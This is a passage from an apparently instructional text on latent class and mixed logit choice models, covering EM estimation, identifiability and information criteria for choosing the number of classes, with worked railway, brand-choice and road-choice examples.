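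### The expectation-maximization algorithm

If the analyst knew everyone's class, they could count the members of each class to get the shares, then run a separate logit on each class's choices. Because class is unobserved, the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm treats it as missing data. It fills in the memberships with probabilities, fits the model as if those probabilities were correct, and repeats. The steps below follow Greene.

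1. Choose starting values, for example equal shares, and for every class the coefficients of a single logit, shifted by a small and different amount in each class. Without the shift, everyone's posterior membership probabilities equal the class shares, every class's new coefficients are the same as before, and the algorithm never moves.
2. Compute each person's posterior membership probabilities from the current shares and coefficients.
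3. Set each class's new share to the average of its posterior probabilities over all people. With a membership model, fit the second logit to those probabilities instead.
4. For each class, fit a logit to everybody's choices, weighting each person by the probability of belonging to that class. Someone at 0.96 counts almost fully toward one class and slightly toward the other.
5. Compute the log-likelihood. If it has risen by less than some small amount, stop; otherwise return to step 2.

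Suppose the railway has recorded four choices by each of 1,000 travelers, in exactly the proportions that the true shares and probabilities imply. An analyst who doesn't know the true values starts by guessing that the two classes have equal shares, and that one takes the fast train 70% of the time and the other 50%.

| Fast tickets out of four | Travelers | Probability of being hurried, first round | Probability of being hurried, true values |
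|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 256 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 307 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 230 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 154 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 53 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Averaging the first-round column over the 1,000 travelers gives a new share of 0.53 for the hurried class. Everyone faces the same two trains, so the weighted logit reduces to a weighted average of how often people took the fast one, which is 76% in the hurried class and 51% in the other. After three rounds, the share is 0.54 and the two rates are 80% and 45%. Later rounds slowly approach a share of 0.6 and rates of 80% and 40%.

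No round can lower the likelihood. Write P_iq for the product of person i's choice probabilities in class q. For any weights h_iq that add up to one across the classes,

ln L_i ≥ Σ_q h_iq ln(π_q P_iq / h_iq)

and the two sides are equal when the weights are the posterior membership probabilities. Step 2 makes them equal. Steps 3 and 4 then raise the right-hand side as far as it will go, and the left-hand side must rise at least as much.

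EM progresses slowly near the end, so a loose stopping rule can stop it before it converges. In simulations by Dias and Wedel, which Tuma and Decker summarize, EM did better with a rule based on the absolute change than on the relative change. EM also doesn't produce standard errors as it runs. Greene and Hensher treat the problem as conventional maximum likelihood and get standard errors from the matrix of second derivatives, but they too find that good starting values seem crucial.

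### How a failed fit looks in the output

The likelihood of a latent class model usually has several local maxima, and the one EM reaches depends on where it starts. Two runs from different starting values may stop at different log-likelihoods with different classes, and each result looks normal on its own. The standard precaution is to run the algorithm from many random starts, keep the best result and record how many starts reached it. Hess and colleagues also advise against starting any share at 0 or 1. In EM, a class that starts with a share of zero gets a posterior probability of zero for every person, so its share stays at zero.

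Grün and Leisch (2008), in *Identifiability of Finite Mixtures of Multinomial Logit Models*, fitted two-class models to 400 simulated datasets, using five random starts for each. The first or second run found the best of the five solutions in 86% of datasets, and at least two runs found it in 81%. In the other 19%, only one run found it, so a sixth might have found a better one. These results are encouraging for using five starts, but the models had only two classes with two coefficients each.

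Estimation reaches the best solution less reliably when there are fewer purchases per household. Grün and Leisch fitted four classes to 2,798 ketchup purchases by 300 households. The classes differed in their liking for four brands and their response to price, store advertising and displays. They then split each household's purchases among two, four or eight artificial households, keeping the total number of purchases the same. For each version, they simulated 100 datasets from the fitted model and fitted the model to each dataset from five starts. With the households intact, all five starts reached the best solution in 75% of the datasets. With each household split into eight, all five reached it in 3% of the datasets, and only one of the five did in 67%.

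The class labels are arbitrary. Swapping "class 1" and "class 2" leaves the likelihood unchanged, so a model with three classes has six equivalent best solutions. Two runs can therefore show the same log-likelihood and the same columns of coefficients in a different order. This is harmless unless someone averages coefficients across runs, which would mix those of different classes. Sorting the classes by share gives a consistent order if the shares are well apart. Grün and Leisch instead match each new solution to the original by choosing the class order that brings the coefficients closest.

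A class can also vanish, either because its share shrinks toward zero or because its coefficients drift until they match another class's. The log-likelihood is then barely higher than that of a model with one class fewer, and the standard errors on the surplus class are very large or the software fails to compute them. Tuma and Decker recommend inspecting the eigenvalues of the information matrix, which measures how sharply the likelihood curves around the solution. An eigenvalue near zero means that the likelihood is nearly flat in some direction, as it is when two classes coincide. If all the eigenvalues are positive, the solution is a local maximum, but there may be an equally high one elsewhere.

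A coefficient can have no finite estimate when everyone in a class always makes the same choice. Suppose a class has made 100 choices between brand A and brand B, all of them A. A constant of 5 in favor of A implies a 99.3% chance of choosing it and a log-likelihood of −0.67 for these choices. A constant of 10 raises the log-likelihood to −0.005, and 15 brings it closer to zero. A larger constant always fits better, so the estimate depends on when the algorithm stops. The output shows a huge coefficient with a huge standard error, and the coefficient grows if the analyst tightens the stopping rule. The predicted probabilities are still usable, and the class may be real, since some shoppers do buy only one brand. But the analyst should either report it as a class that always buys A or add a penalty on large coefficients, and shouldn't interpret the size of the original estimate.

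Dropping the household identifiers from the ketchup data could cause this problem. Grün and Leisch point out that four classes could then separate the four brands completely, with each class containing the purchases of a single brand.

### How many repeated choices the classes need

Some failures come from the data rather than the algorithm. Grün and Leisch prove that a mixture of at most S logit classes is identified under three conditions. The first requires people who face the same attribute values at least 2S − 1 times. To see why, suppose everyone answers one yes-or-no question N times. The analyst observes the proportions of people who said yes 0, 1, 2 and up to N times, and N of these proportions are independent. The 2S − 1 unknowns are S probabilities of saying yes and S − 1 class shares. Two classes therefore need three repeats, and four classes need seven.

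The second condition rules out solutions that join one class's answers at some attribute values to another class's answers at other values. Suppose there are two equally large classes and an attribute x that is either 0 or 1, and each person sees only one of these values. In the first class, the utility difference is −2 + 4x, so the chance of saying yes rises from 12% at x = 0 to 88% at x = 1. In the second, it is 2 − 4x, so the chance falls from 88% to 12%. With many answers per person, we can learn that at each value of x half the people say yes 12% of the time and half 88%. But two equally large classes that ignored x, one always at 12% and the other always at 88%, would produce the same distribution of answers. When Grün and Leisch simulated this case with ten answers per person, the estimates were scattered over both solutions. With five values of x between 0 and 1, the estimates clustered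 around the true solution, because at x = 0.5 both true classes say yes 50% of the time, while the classes that ignore x stay at 12% and 88%.

With a constant and one attribute, the condition requires more distinct attribute values than classes. Having the same person answer at several values also helps, because those answers show which halves belong together. The third condition, familiar from regression, is that no attribute is an exact linear combination of the others.

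These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and real data rarely come close to meeting them everywhere. For the ketchup purchases, Grün and Leisch had to group prices into three bands to find any repeats, and even then only 9% of the combinations of household and attribute values had the seven purchases needed for four classes. They still concluded that the data identify the model, because enough households met the requirement at two or more sets of attribute values.

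### Shares, coefficients and members

Recovering a class can mean estimating its share, estimating its coefficients or finding its members. A study may estimate the shares and coefficients well but still put many people in the wrong class. In the railway example, this happens even if the analyst knows the true shares and probabilities. Assigning each traveler to the more probable class puts everyone with three or four fast tickets among the hurried, which misplaces 18% of travelers. The group labeled hurried contains 56% of customers instead of the true 60%, and its members took the fast train 86% of the time instead of 80%, because hurried people who happened to buy two or fewer fast tickets were assigned to the other group. Those labeled thrifty took it 35% of the time instead of 40%. This is why EM splits each person between the classes. With 16 choices per traveler, assigning each one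 to the more probable class would misplace only 4%.

In Greene's shoe example, the true class shares were 50%, 25% and 25%, and the model estimated 51%, 24% and 26%. Greene comments that the model "worked," which is true of the shares. The fitting procedure makes the average posterior probability of each class equal its estimated share, so that match is not evidence that the model put the right shoppers in each class.

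Similar classes are hard to recover because each choice carries little information about membership. If thrifty travelers took the fast train 70% of the time instead of 40%, four fast tickets in a row would raise the probability of being hurried only from 0.60 to 0.72. Small classes are hard to recover because few respondents belong to them. Tuma and Decker cite a rule of thumb of 30 respondents per segment, so a class with a 5% share would require a sample of at least 600. This rule doesn't account for how similar the classes are. They also report that Andrews, Ainslie and Currim fitted choice models to 288 artificial datasets and found that the models generally fitted better when the classes were further apart and the choices less noisy.

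Hess and colleagues, for example, fitted latent class models to a Danish survey in which car travelers chose between a cheaper, slower trip and a faster, more expensive one. With two classes of people on shopping trips, their estimates imply that 21% value an hour at about 103 kroner and 79% at about 14. Adding a third class splits the larger group into one that values an hour at about 10 kroner and one at about 24, and raises the smaller group's value to about 130. The log-likelihood improves by only 0.8, and neither of the two new shares is clearly different from zero. For commuters, leisure travelers and those on miscellaneous trips, the third class did not change the average value of time or its spread. Models with more than three classes collapsed back to fewer.

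### Brand choice

Kamakura and Russell estimated a brand-choice model in which each segment has one price coefficient for all brands. The number of sales a brand loses to a rival's price cut then depends on which segments buy it.

Suppose two equally large segments choose among national brands A and B and a store's own label. The first segment has a price coefficient of −1 per dollar and buys A 80% of the time and each of the others 10%. The second has a coefficient of −4 and buys A 10% of the time and each of the others 45%. If the store cuts the price of its label by 10 cents, the logit formula for each segment implies that A loses 1.3 percentage points of market share and B loses 4.1, although A is a much bigger brand. A single logit would spread the same total loss in proportion to market share, taking 3.4 points from A and 2.1 from B, so it would overstate the store label's threat to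 A and understate its threat to B.

*A Segment-Level Model of Category Volume and Brand Choice*, a 1996 study of paper towels, extended the approach to cover how much people buy as well as which brand they choose. It classed about 71% of households as switchers and divided them into five segments. In two of the largest segments, both very sensitive to price, store brands made up about 30% of purchases. Fewer than 10% of the households loyal to one brand were insensitive to price.

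### Road choice in New Zealand

Greene and Hensher used a survey of 274 drivers from six New Zealand cities and regional centers. Interviewers with laptops showed each driver 16 sets of three hypothetical roads for a long trip: a two-lane road, a four-lane road, and a four-lane road with a wide grass median. The roads differed in travel time, running costs, tolls, curviness and the percentage of the trip spent with another vehicle close behind. They tried models with two to five classes and chose three. The log-likelihood was −3,533 with three classes, compared with −4,095 for a single logit.

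| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Single logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of drivers | 32% | 27% | 41% | 100% |
| Minute on two lanes | −0.0089 | −0.0090 | −0.0051 | −0.0054 |
| Minute on four lanes, no median | −0.0112 | −0.0068 | −0.0063 | −0.0048 |
| Minute on four lanes, median | −0.0035 | −0.0062 | −0.0042 | −0.0038 |
| Percentage point of trip tailgated | −0.0098 | −0.0308 | −0.0039 | −0.0106 |
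| Dollar of tolls and running costs | −0.157 | −0.074 | −0.245 | −0.129 |
| Constant for four lanes, no median | 2.03 | 0.96 | −0.35 | 0.22 |
| Constant for four lanes, median | 3.07 | 0.68 | −0.29 | 0.72 |
| Value of an hour on two lanes | $3.39 | $7.33 | $1.26 | $2.52 |

The constants measure how much a type of road is preferred to a two-lane road, beyond what time and the other attributes explain. Two coefficients are too imprecise to distinguish from zero: the class 1 coefficient for travel time on the road with a median, and the class 3 coefficient for tailgating. The average value of an hour across the three classes, weighted by class share, is $3.58, well above the single logit's $2.52.

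Greene and Hensher describe class 3 as having a low value of time, class 1 a medium one and class 2 a high one. The other coefficients suggest that drivers in class 3 mainly want a cheap trip, while those in class 2 dislike being tailgated and are the least bothered by paying. They also suggest that class 1 drivers stand out for how much they care about the type of road, so "medium value of time" would be a misleading name for that class. For an hour's drive, with everything else equal, the estimates imply odds of about 30 to 1 that a class 1 driver picks a four-lane road with a median over a two-lane road.

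Dividing by the cost coefficient converts this into a willingness to pay about $22 extra for the better road, compared with $11 in class 2 and slightly less than zero in class 3. The $22 figure is the least trustworthy because no driver in the survey faced a surcharge near that size for an hour on a better road. Tolls went no higher than $3 for trips of up to an hour and $15 for the longest trips. The figure therefore assumes that the twenty-second dollar matters exactly as much as the first.

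## Choosing the number of classes

An analyst has to choose the number of classes before running the EM algorithm. Analysts usually fit a model with one class, then two, then three and so on, and compare the results.

### Why a better fit is not enough

A model with three classes can reproduce a model with two, either by giving the third class a share of zero or by giving it the same coefficients as one of the others, so its maximum log-likelihood can't be lower. If the software reports a lower one, the algorithm has stopped at a local maximum. In practice the log-likelihood almost always rises, because the extra class can fit random variation in the sample.

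Suppose 100 identical travelers each choose at random between a fast train and a slow one, twice. About half should pick the same train both times. If 56 do, and the two trains are equally popular overall, two equal classes reproduce the results exactly, with one taking the fast train 67% of the time and the other 33%. Twice the log-likelihood is then 1.4 higher than with one class. If only 44 travelers repeat their choice, no pair of classes fits better than a single class, so the gain is zero.

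The textbook method for judging such a gain is the likelihood-ratio test, but its standard cutoff is too high here. That cutoff comes from a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are added parameters, which twice the gain in log-likelihood should follow if the smaller model is true. The second class adds two parameters (its share and its probability of taking the fast train), so twice the gain would have to exceed 6.0 to be significant at the 5% level. In this example, though, the gain is exactly zero about half the time when the smaller model is true, which never happens with a chi-square variable, and the correct cutoff is about 2.7.

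The chi-square result assumes that the smaller model corresponds to a single point inside the larger model's range of parameters, but with mixtures it corresponds to many points. If the third class has a share of zero, its coefficients can take any value without affecting the likelihood, and if it duplicates another class, the two can divide their joint share in any way. *Model Selection and Parameter Estimation of One-Dimensional Gaussian Mixture Models* (2024) notes that this ambiguity also makes estimates converge more slowly than usual when the model has surplus classes, and that each additional surplus class slows them further.

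An analyst can instead find the cutoff by simulation, using the parametric bootstrap. To test three classes against two, the analyst generates many datasets from the fitted two-class model, fits both models to each one, and checks how often the gain in fit is as large as in the real data. *Order Selection in Finite Mixtures of Linear Regressions* (Depraetere and Vandebroek, 2011) reports favorable results for this test from an earlier simulation study, but leaves it out of its own simulations because of the computing time. With 99 simulated datasets and 20 random starts per model, a single comparison takes nearly 4,000 fits.

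### Four information criteria

Most analysts use an information criterion, which adds a penalty for each parameter to a measure of misfit. Write ln L for the maximized log-likelihood, k for the number of parameters and N for the sample size. The four most common criteria in marketing are

AIC = −2 ln L + 2k

AIC3 = −2 ln L + 3k

BIC = −2 ln L + k ln N

CAIC = −2 ln L + k(ln N + 1)

The analyst chooses the number of classes that gives the lowest value of an information criterion. Hirotugu Akaike derived AIC as an estimate of how much information is lost when the fitted model is used in place of the true distribution. BIC approximates the model's posterior probability. Hamparsum Bozdogan's CAIC modifies AIC so that the penalty grows with the sample size. Bozdogan also proposed AIC3 for mixture models, conjecturing that the likelihood-ratio statistic behaves as if each added parameter brought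 two degrees of freedom instead of one.

Suppose 150 people each answer 18 questions, and each new class adds 15 parameters (14 taste coefficients and a class share). The table shows how much twice the log-likelihood must increase to justify another class, and what that increase means for a typical person's set of 18 answers.

| Criterion | Required rise in 2 ln L | Answers must become more probable by |
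|---|---|---|
| AIC | 30 | 11% |
| AIC3 | 45 | 16% |
| BIC, N = 150 people | 75 | 28% |
| CAIC, N = 150 people | 90 | 35% |
| BIC, N = 2,700 answers | 119 | 48% |

Adding a third class of Danish shopping trips in the previous section raised twice the log-likelihood by only 1.6, less than AIC's penalty for a single parameter, so AIC, AIC3, BIC and CAIC all reject it. A rise of 60 would justify another class under AIC and AIC3 but not under BIC or CAIC.

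Depraetere and Vandebroek point out that the derivations of AIC and BIC rely on the same conditions as the chi-square test, and that mixture models violate those conditions. The case for using these criteria on a latent class model therefore depends mostly on how well they perform in simulations.

### Counting people or answers

The last row of the table differs from the third only in its definition of N. Stata defines N in its BIC formula as the number of observations. For mixed-effects regressions, which also have several observations per person, *Bayesian Information Criterion for Linear Mixed-effects Models* (2021) found that the R packages nlme and lme4 and the MIXED procedure in SPSS use the number of observations, while Monolix and the NLMIXED procedure in SAS use the number of people.

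The ln N in BIC reflects how quickly information about a parameter accumulates. Asking the same 150 people more questions can establish which class each belongs to, but after that it adds no information about the class shares, so information about the shares depends on the number of people. It is less clear which N suits the taste coefficients. If everyone in a class has identical tastes, as the model assumes, each answer is new evidence about the class's coefficients, which is a reason to count answers. If tastes vary within the class, later answers from one person mostly reveal that person's own tastes, and the number of people matters more.

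Work on mixed-effects models splits the penalty in a similar way. *The Effective Sample Size in Bayesian Information Criterion* (2022) cites a derivation by Delattre, Lavielle and Poursat. In it, the penalty for parameters that describe variation between people depends on the number of people, while the penalty for coefficients common to everyone depends on the total number of observations.

Counting people is the better default for a latent class logit, because people are the independent units in the likelihood and identical tastes within a class are rarely believable. Counting answers increases the required rise by 15 × ln 18, or about 43, however many people take part, so the choice matters most in small studies. A careful analyst will calculate both versions and report any disagreement.

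### Criteria that reward clear membership

Some criteria also penalize a model for leaving people's membership uncertain. They measure the uncertainty by entropy. If p_iq is person i's posterior probability of belonging to class q, the total entropy is

EN = −Σ_i Σ_q p_iq ln p_iq

Someone who certainly belongs to one class adds nothing to this sum, and someone split evenly between two classes adds 0.69. The best-known criterion of this kind, ICL-BIC, is

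ICL-BIC = BIC + 2 EN

The entropy penalty can be large enough to make ICL-BIC select too few classes. In the previous section's railway example, 1,000 travelers made four choices each, and 60% of the travelers were hurried. Moving from one class to two raises twice the log-likelihood by 139 and BIC's penalty by 14, so BIC correctly selects two classes. But many travelers could belong to either class, so the entropy term adds 813 to the penalty and ICL-BIC selects one class. With 16 choices per traveler, twice the log-likelihood rises by about 1,550 and the entropy term is about 210, so ICL-BIC selects two.

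Although the travelers were equally divided in both cases, the data could sort them better in one than in the other. ICL-BIC is therefore useful to a company that wants to send each customer a different offer, but it can select one class even when the population contains two.

### Andrews and Currim's test on simulated shoppers

Sarstedt (2006), in *Sample- and segment-size specific Model Selection in Mixture Regression Analysis*, examined 32 applications of mixture models in leading marketing journals from 2000 to 2006. BIC appeared in 25, AIC in eight, and AIC3 and CAIC in two each. Of the 32 articles, 28 gave no reason for their choice of criterion.

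Rick Andrews and Imran Currim (2003), in *A Comparison of Segment Retention Criteria for Finite Mixture Logit Models*, supplied evidence for the latent class logit itself. They simulated supermarket purchases by households whose true classes they knew. The shoppers chose among brands that differed in two yes-or-no attributes, such as promotions, and one continuous attribute, such as price. Andrews and Currim varied seven features of the data:

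- the number of classes (two or three)
- the average gap between the classes' coefficients (1.0, 1.5 or 2.0)
- the number of households (100 or 300)
- the average number of purchases per household (5 or 10)
- the number of brands (3 or 6)
- the variance of the random term (the logit's usual value or 50% more)
- the share of the smallest class (5–10%, 10–20% or 20–30%)

The study used three datasets for each of the 288 combinations, 864 in all. Besides the four criteria above, it tested ICOMP, which penalizes imprecise and correlated estimates; NEC, which divides entropy by the improvement over a single class; and the log-likelihood of purchases by 100 households left out of the estimation.

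They then simulated 100 larger datasets, each with six classes and 400 households making ten purchases on average. This test was easier in other respects, because the classes were far apart and each had a share of at least 10%.

| | Two or three classes: correct | Too few | Too many | Six classes: correct | Too few | Too many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 61% | 20% | 19% | 52% | 17% | 31% |
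| AIC3 | 61% | 37% | 2% | 59% | 22% | 19% |
| BIC | 38% | 62% | 0% | 54% | 36% | 10% |
| CAIC | 33% | 67% | 0% | 53% | 38% | 9% |

In the main test, the log-likelihood on new households ranked just below AIC and AIC3, but it chose too many classes in 17% of datasets. ICOMP ranked next, and NEC did about as well as BIC. When the data had six classes, the log-likelihood on new households chose the correct number in 54% of datasets, ICOMP in 44% and NEC in 2%.

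AIC and AIC3 tied in the main test. Andrews and Currim preferred AIC3 because it rarely gave too many classes, and they had found that surplus classes distort the estimates of individual tastes more than missing ones do. A surplus class is sometimes tiny, with extreme coefficients. They also took AIC3's success as support for Bozdogan's conjecture. That inference is weaker, since a penalty of three per parameter may just have suited the amount of data. With 100 to 300 households, BIC's penalty per parameter is between 4.6 and 5.7 if N counts households, and between 6.2 and 8.0 if it counts purchases. Many real differences between small or similar classes did not improve the fit enough to outweigh that penalty.

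All the criteria generally did better with fewer classes, wider gaps between them, more data and less noise. They also did better with six brands than with three, which Andrews and Currim had not expected.

AIC3 is a sensible criterion to try first when a few hundred people make five or ten choices each. But even AIC3 gave the wrong number of classes in 39% of the simulated datasets, and the simulations favored the latent class model in two ways. Every dataset had at least two classes, so the simulations did not show how often a criterion would split a population with only one. Everyone in a class also had identical tastes.

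### Tests on regressions

Most later simulations use mixtures of linear regressions, in which people give numerical ratings instead of making choices. A rating carries more information than a choice, and the analyst can misspecify the shape or variance of its random error. The results are therefore indirect evidence about the latent class logit.

AIC3 also did well in *Determining the number of components in mixture regression models* (Brochado and Martins, 2020), which compared 26 criteria on 7,776 datasets that varied in nine features. It chose the correct number of classes in 71% of the datasets, compared with 70% for ICL-BIC, 63% for AIC and 58% for BIC. When BIC was wrong, it nearly always chose too few classes. In an earlier test by Sarstedt, BIC's success rates approached 100% as the sample grew to 500, but that test used only two classes with widely separated coefficients.

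Small classes are hardest to find when they resemble larger ones. Oliveira-Brochado and Martins (2014), in *Identifying Small Market Segments with Mixture Regression Models*, simulated datasets of 300 people, of whom 5–10% formed a "satellite" of one of two large classes. When the satellite's coefficients were far from those of the large class, AIC3 selected the right number of classes in 78% of datasets and BIC in 77%. When the coefficients were close, the figures fell to 34% and 18%. In these harder cases, BIC selected too few classes in 74% of datasets, while AIC3 selected too few and too many about equally often. BIC alone is therefore not enough to rule out a small market niche.

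Collinearity, or correlation between the attributes, also leads to undercounting. The variance inflation factor measures how much it increases the variance of a coefficient's estimate. In a simulation of regression mixtures, the average success rate of the four best criteria, including AIC3, fell by 21 percentage points when the factor rose from 1 to 2.4, and by 47 points when it rose to 10.7. Assignments to classes also became less accurate, even in models with the right number of classes. Surveys can prevent this problem by varying the attributes independently, but purchase records often have it, for instance when stores advertise a brand only in the weeks they discount it.

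Depraetere and Vandebroek tested how well 18 criteria choose the number of classes when the model is wrong. They tried the criteria under eight conditions, simulating one, two or three classes with samples of 300 or 600. The table gives the share of datasets in which each of four criteria selected the true number of classes, when the models were estimated with a method that discourages spurious classes with very small error variances.

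| | AIC | AIC3 | BIC | ICL-BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct model | 58% | 84% | 99% | 94% |
| One relevant attribute missing | 8% | 26% | 63% | 53% |
| Errors with heavy tails | 7% | 14% | 47% | 86% |
| Skewed errors | 3% | 4% | 19% | 87% |
| Error variance differs within a class | 2% | 7% | 49% | 79% |

AIC3 almost always selected too many classes when the model assumed the wrong error distribution. *Semiparametric robust mixture of experts based on nonparametric maximum likelihood* (2026) also found that regression mixtures that assume normal errors tend to have too many components when the true errors are not normal, and that more flexible error distributions largely prevent this.

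BIC chose the correct number of classes less often in larger samples. With one true class and heavy-tailed errors, it was correct in 28% of datasets with 300 observations but only 4% of those with 600. With unequal error variances, its success rate fell from 14% to zero. A latent class logit has no separate error variance to misspecify, but a similar problem can arise if people in the same class have different tastes.

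### Variation within classes

Andrews, Ansari and Currim (2002), in *Hierarchical Bayes Versus Finite Mixture Conjoint Analysis Models*, simulated 144 datasets, each with 150 people rating 18 or 27 product descriptions. The people came from one, two or three groups, and each person's tastes varied around their group's average. They then fitted a model that assumes everyone in a class has the same tastes, adding classes until BIC stopped improving. CAIC gave the same number of classes as BIC in every dataset.

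| True number of groups | 1 class | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Two | 0 | 42 | 14 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 64 |
| Three | 0 | 0 | 49 | 11 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 64 |

BIC selected the true number of classes in 95 datasets and too many in the other 49. It never selected too few, whereas it did so 62% of the time in Andrews and Currim's simulated purchases. Ratings are more informative than choices, which would make both real groups and variation within them easier to detect. The most worrying result is that BIC selected two or more classes in 12 of the 16 datasets that had only one group.

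Andrews and colleagues did not regard every extra class as overfitting, because some may be needed to represent variation within groups. For example, a model with several classes may describe five people with slightly different tastes better than a model that treats them as identical, even though the five people are not five segments. This is a good defense of the fitted model as an approximation, but it also means that the number of classes does not estimate the number of groups.

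A larger sample widens the gap between the two numbers. Suppose that splitting a class in two makes a typical person's answers 2% more probable, because it captures a little of the variation inside the class. Twice the log-likelihood then rises by about 0.04 per person. With 150 people and 15 new parameters, the total rise is 6, far below the 75 that BIC requires. But the rise is proportional to the number of people, while the requirement grows only with its logarithm. At about 3,000 people, the rise and the requirement are both about 120, and in any larger sample BIC favors the split. If the improvement per person is smaller, BIC still favors the split once the sample is large enough.

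Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, proved a general version of this result for Bayesian mixture models, which assign a probability to each possible number of components. They assume that no finite mixture of the chosen component distributions, such as normals, matches the true distribution exactly, but that mixtures with enough components can come arbitrarily close. Under some technical conditions, the probability of any particular number of components then goes to zero as the sample grows.

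The proof has two steps. First, with enough data, the fitted distribution must come arbitrarily close to the true one. Second, for any k, mixtures with at most k components stay at least some fixed distance away from the true distribution. Enough data will therefore rule out any given number of components. Setting a maximum in advance doesn't help, because the probability typically concentrates on that maximum.

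Cai and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with 50 to 10,000 observations. The estimated number of components settled at two when the data came from two normal distributions, but kept rising when they came from two Laplace distributions, which have a sharper peak and heavier tails. It also rose when only 1% of the data came from a Laplace distribution. In measurements of gene activity in mouse brain cells, the estimate matched the accepted number of cell types with 100 cells, but rose above it as the researchers added data, up to 3,008 cells.

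The theorem does not apply directly to the latent class logit. If everyone answers the same fixed list of questions, the number of possible sets of answers is finite, and a finite number of classes can match their probabilities exactly, even when tastes vary continuously. For one yes-or-no question asked four times, three classes are always enough. The number of classes therefore stops growing at some point as the sample grows, but this limit depends on the questionnaire and can be very high when prices and other attributes take many values. An analyst with a large panel may still find that every increase in the sample adds another class.

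Statisticians have begun to develop criteria that tolerate some misfit. *Structurally Aware Robust Model Selection for Mixtures* (2024) argues that an earlier method, which allowed for misfit in the population as a whole, need not settle on a meaningful number of components. Its own criterion uses models the analyst has already fitted, so it requires little extra computation. A follow-up, *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* (2026), defines the goal as recovering the true number of components whenever each one is close enough to its assumed shape. The analyst still has to decide how close is enough, which in a market study means deciding how much people's tastes can differ before they belong in separate segments.

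### Predicting choices and claiming that groups exist

A railway that wants to forecast ticket sales should use four classes if they improve the forecasts, even if passengers' tastes actually vary continuously. If it plans to design a separate service for each class, it needs stronger evidence that the classes are distinct groups, because it could spend money on dividing passengers where there is no real gap in their tastes.

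Depraetere and Vandebroek found that recovering the true number of classes and predicting new data can require different criteria. With skewed errors, ICL-BIC selected the true number of classes in 87% of datasets but the model that best predicted a new sample in only 5%. AIC selected the true number in 3% and the best predictor in 57%. The extra classes did not correspond to groups, but they helped the model reproduce the skewed distribution.

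For prediction, AIC3 is a reasonable starting point, although a test on new data is better. A claim that distinct groups exist needs more support, because an information criterion compares only the models that the analyst has fitted. Among latent class models, BIC can show that four classes fit better than three after accounting for the extra parameters. To compare four classes with one continuous distribution, the analyst has to fit the continuous model too.

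The number of classes in the population can also differ from the number represented in a sample. For example, a class with a 1% share has a 22% chance of having no members in a sample of 150 people. *Bayesian Finite Mixture Models* (2024) distinguishes the two numbers and notes that maximum likelihood usually does not.

### A procedure for choosing

1. Before fitting anything, decide whether the aim is to predict choices, to target individuals or to claim that groups exist. Set the smallest class that would be useful.
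2. Fit one class, then two, and continue until at least two models past the lowest BIC. Use at least 20 random starts for small models and more as classes are added, because the best solution usually becomes harder to find. In one medical latent class analysis, 91% of starts reached it with five classes, 42% with six and only 1% with eight. If only one start reaches the best solution, run more before comparing criteria.
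3. Tabulate AIC, AIC3, BIC, CAIC and ICL-BIC for every model, and state whether N counts people or answers. In the medical example, BIC and CAIC were lowest at six classes, while AIC was still falling at eleven, the largest number tried. When the criteria disagree like this, keep the whole range as candidates. A low ICL-BIC matters most if the aim is to target individuals.
4. Check the size of each class in people, not only as a percentage. The rule of thumb of 30 respondents per segment that Tuma and Decker cite is a useful warning level. Treat a tiny class with extreme coefficients as a possible accident of the sample, and look at the answers of the people in it. They may have clicked through the survey without reading it, or they may be a real niche that needs a larger study.
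5. Draw about 100 new samples of people with replacement, keeping all of each person's choices together, and repeat the selection on each. Match the classes across samples by their coefficients. A class that appears in 95 samples deserves more confidence than one that appears in 40. Then repeat the analysis on random halves and quarters of the data. If the selected number keeps rising with the sample size, variation within classes is a likely reason.
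6. Compare the remaining candidates by what they imply for a decision, such as the predicted response to a price cut. If two classes would receive the same ticket offer, choose the smaller model. Give a class a name only after checking all its coefficients and their standard errors, because it is easy to invent a plausible story for almost any set of numbers. If the claim is that the groups exist, look for evidence that played no part in the fit, such as whether the supposed hurried travelers also pay more for taxis.

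## Fitting a mixed logit

The analyst fits a mixed logit with a continuous mixing distribution by estimating the means, standard deviations and sometimes correlations of the taste coefficients, since the model has no classes. Train (2012) writes in *Mixed Logit* that the model removes three limits of the plain logit: uniform tastes, IIA, and independence between one person's successive choices.

### Averaging the logit over tastes

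The probability of choosing option j is the logit formula averaged over all the tastes in the population:

P(j) = ∫ P(j | β) f(β) dβ

where P(j | β) is the logit probability for someone with coefficients β, and f is the mixing distribution. With a few classes in place of a continuous distribution, the integral becomes the weighted sum of the latent class logit.

IIA holds in a plain logit because the probabilities of any two options have the same denominator. In a mixed logit that denominator varies with β inside the integral, so it no longer cancels. When option k becomes slightly more attractive, it takes share from option j at a rate, per unit of utility, of

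∫ P(j | β) P(k | β) f(β) dβ

When option k's utility rises, option j loses share. In a plain logit, the rate of loss per unit of k's utility is P(j) × P(k), whoever the buyers are, but in a mixed logit it is higher if the people who like k also tend to like j.

In the red bus example, if commuters' taste for buses is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 4, the car's share falls to 44% instead of 33%. This is the same result as with two groups of commuters who each favor a different mode by nine to one. The improvement depends on which coefficient varies. If only the price coefficient varied and all three trips cost the same, the car's share would still fall to 33%.

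The taste for buses in this example could also stand for something the analyst didn't record, such as the lack of privacy on public transport. Bhat, Eluru and Copperman explain in *Flexible Model Structures for Discrete Choice Analysis* that the two interpretations are formally equivalent. A standard deviation from a mixed logit may therefore measure differences in taste, unrecorded features that several options share, or both.

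### One set of tastes per person

With panel data, the analyst has to decide whether a person's tastes stay the same from one choice to the next. Revelt and Train (1998), in *Mixed Logit With Repeated Choices*, studied households that chose appliances under programs offering rebates or loans for efficient models. Their likelihood holds tastes fixed across all of a household's choices:

L_i = ∫ Π_t P(y_it | β) f(β) dβ

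The cross-sectional likelihood moves the product outside the integral, as if people drew new tastes before every choice.

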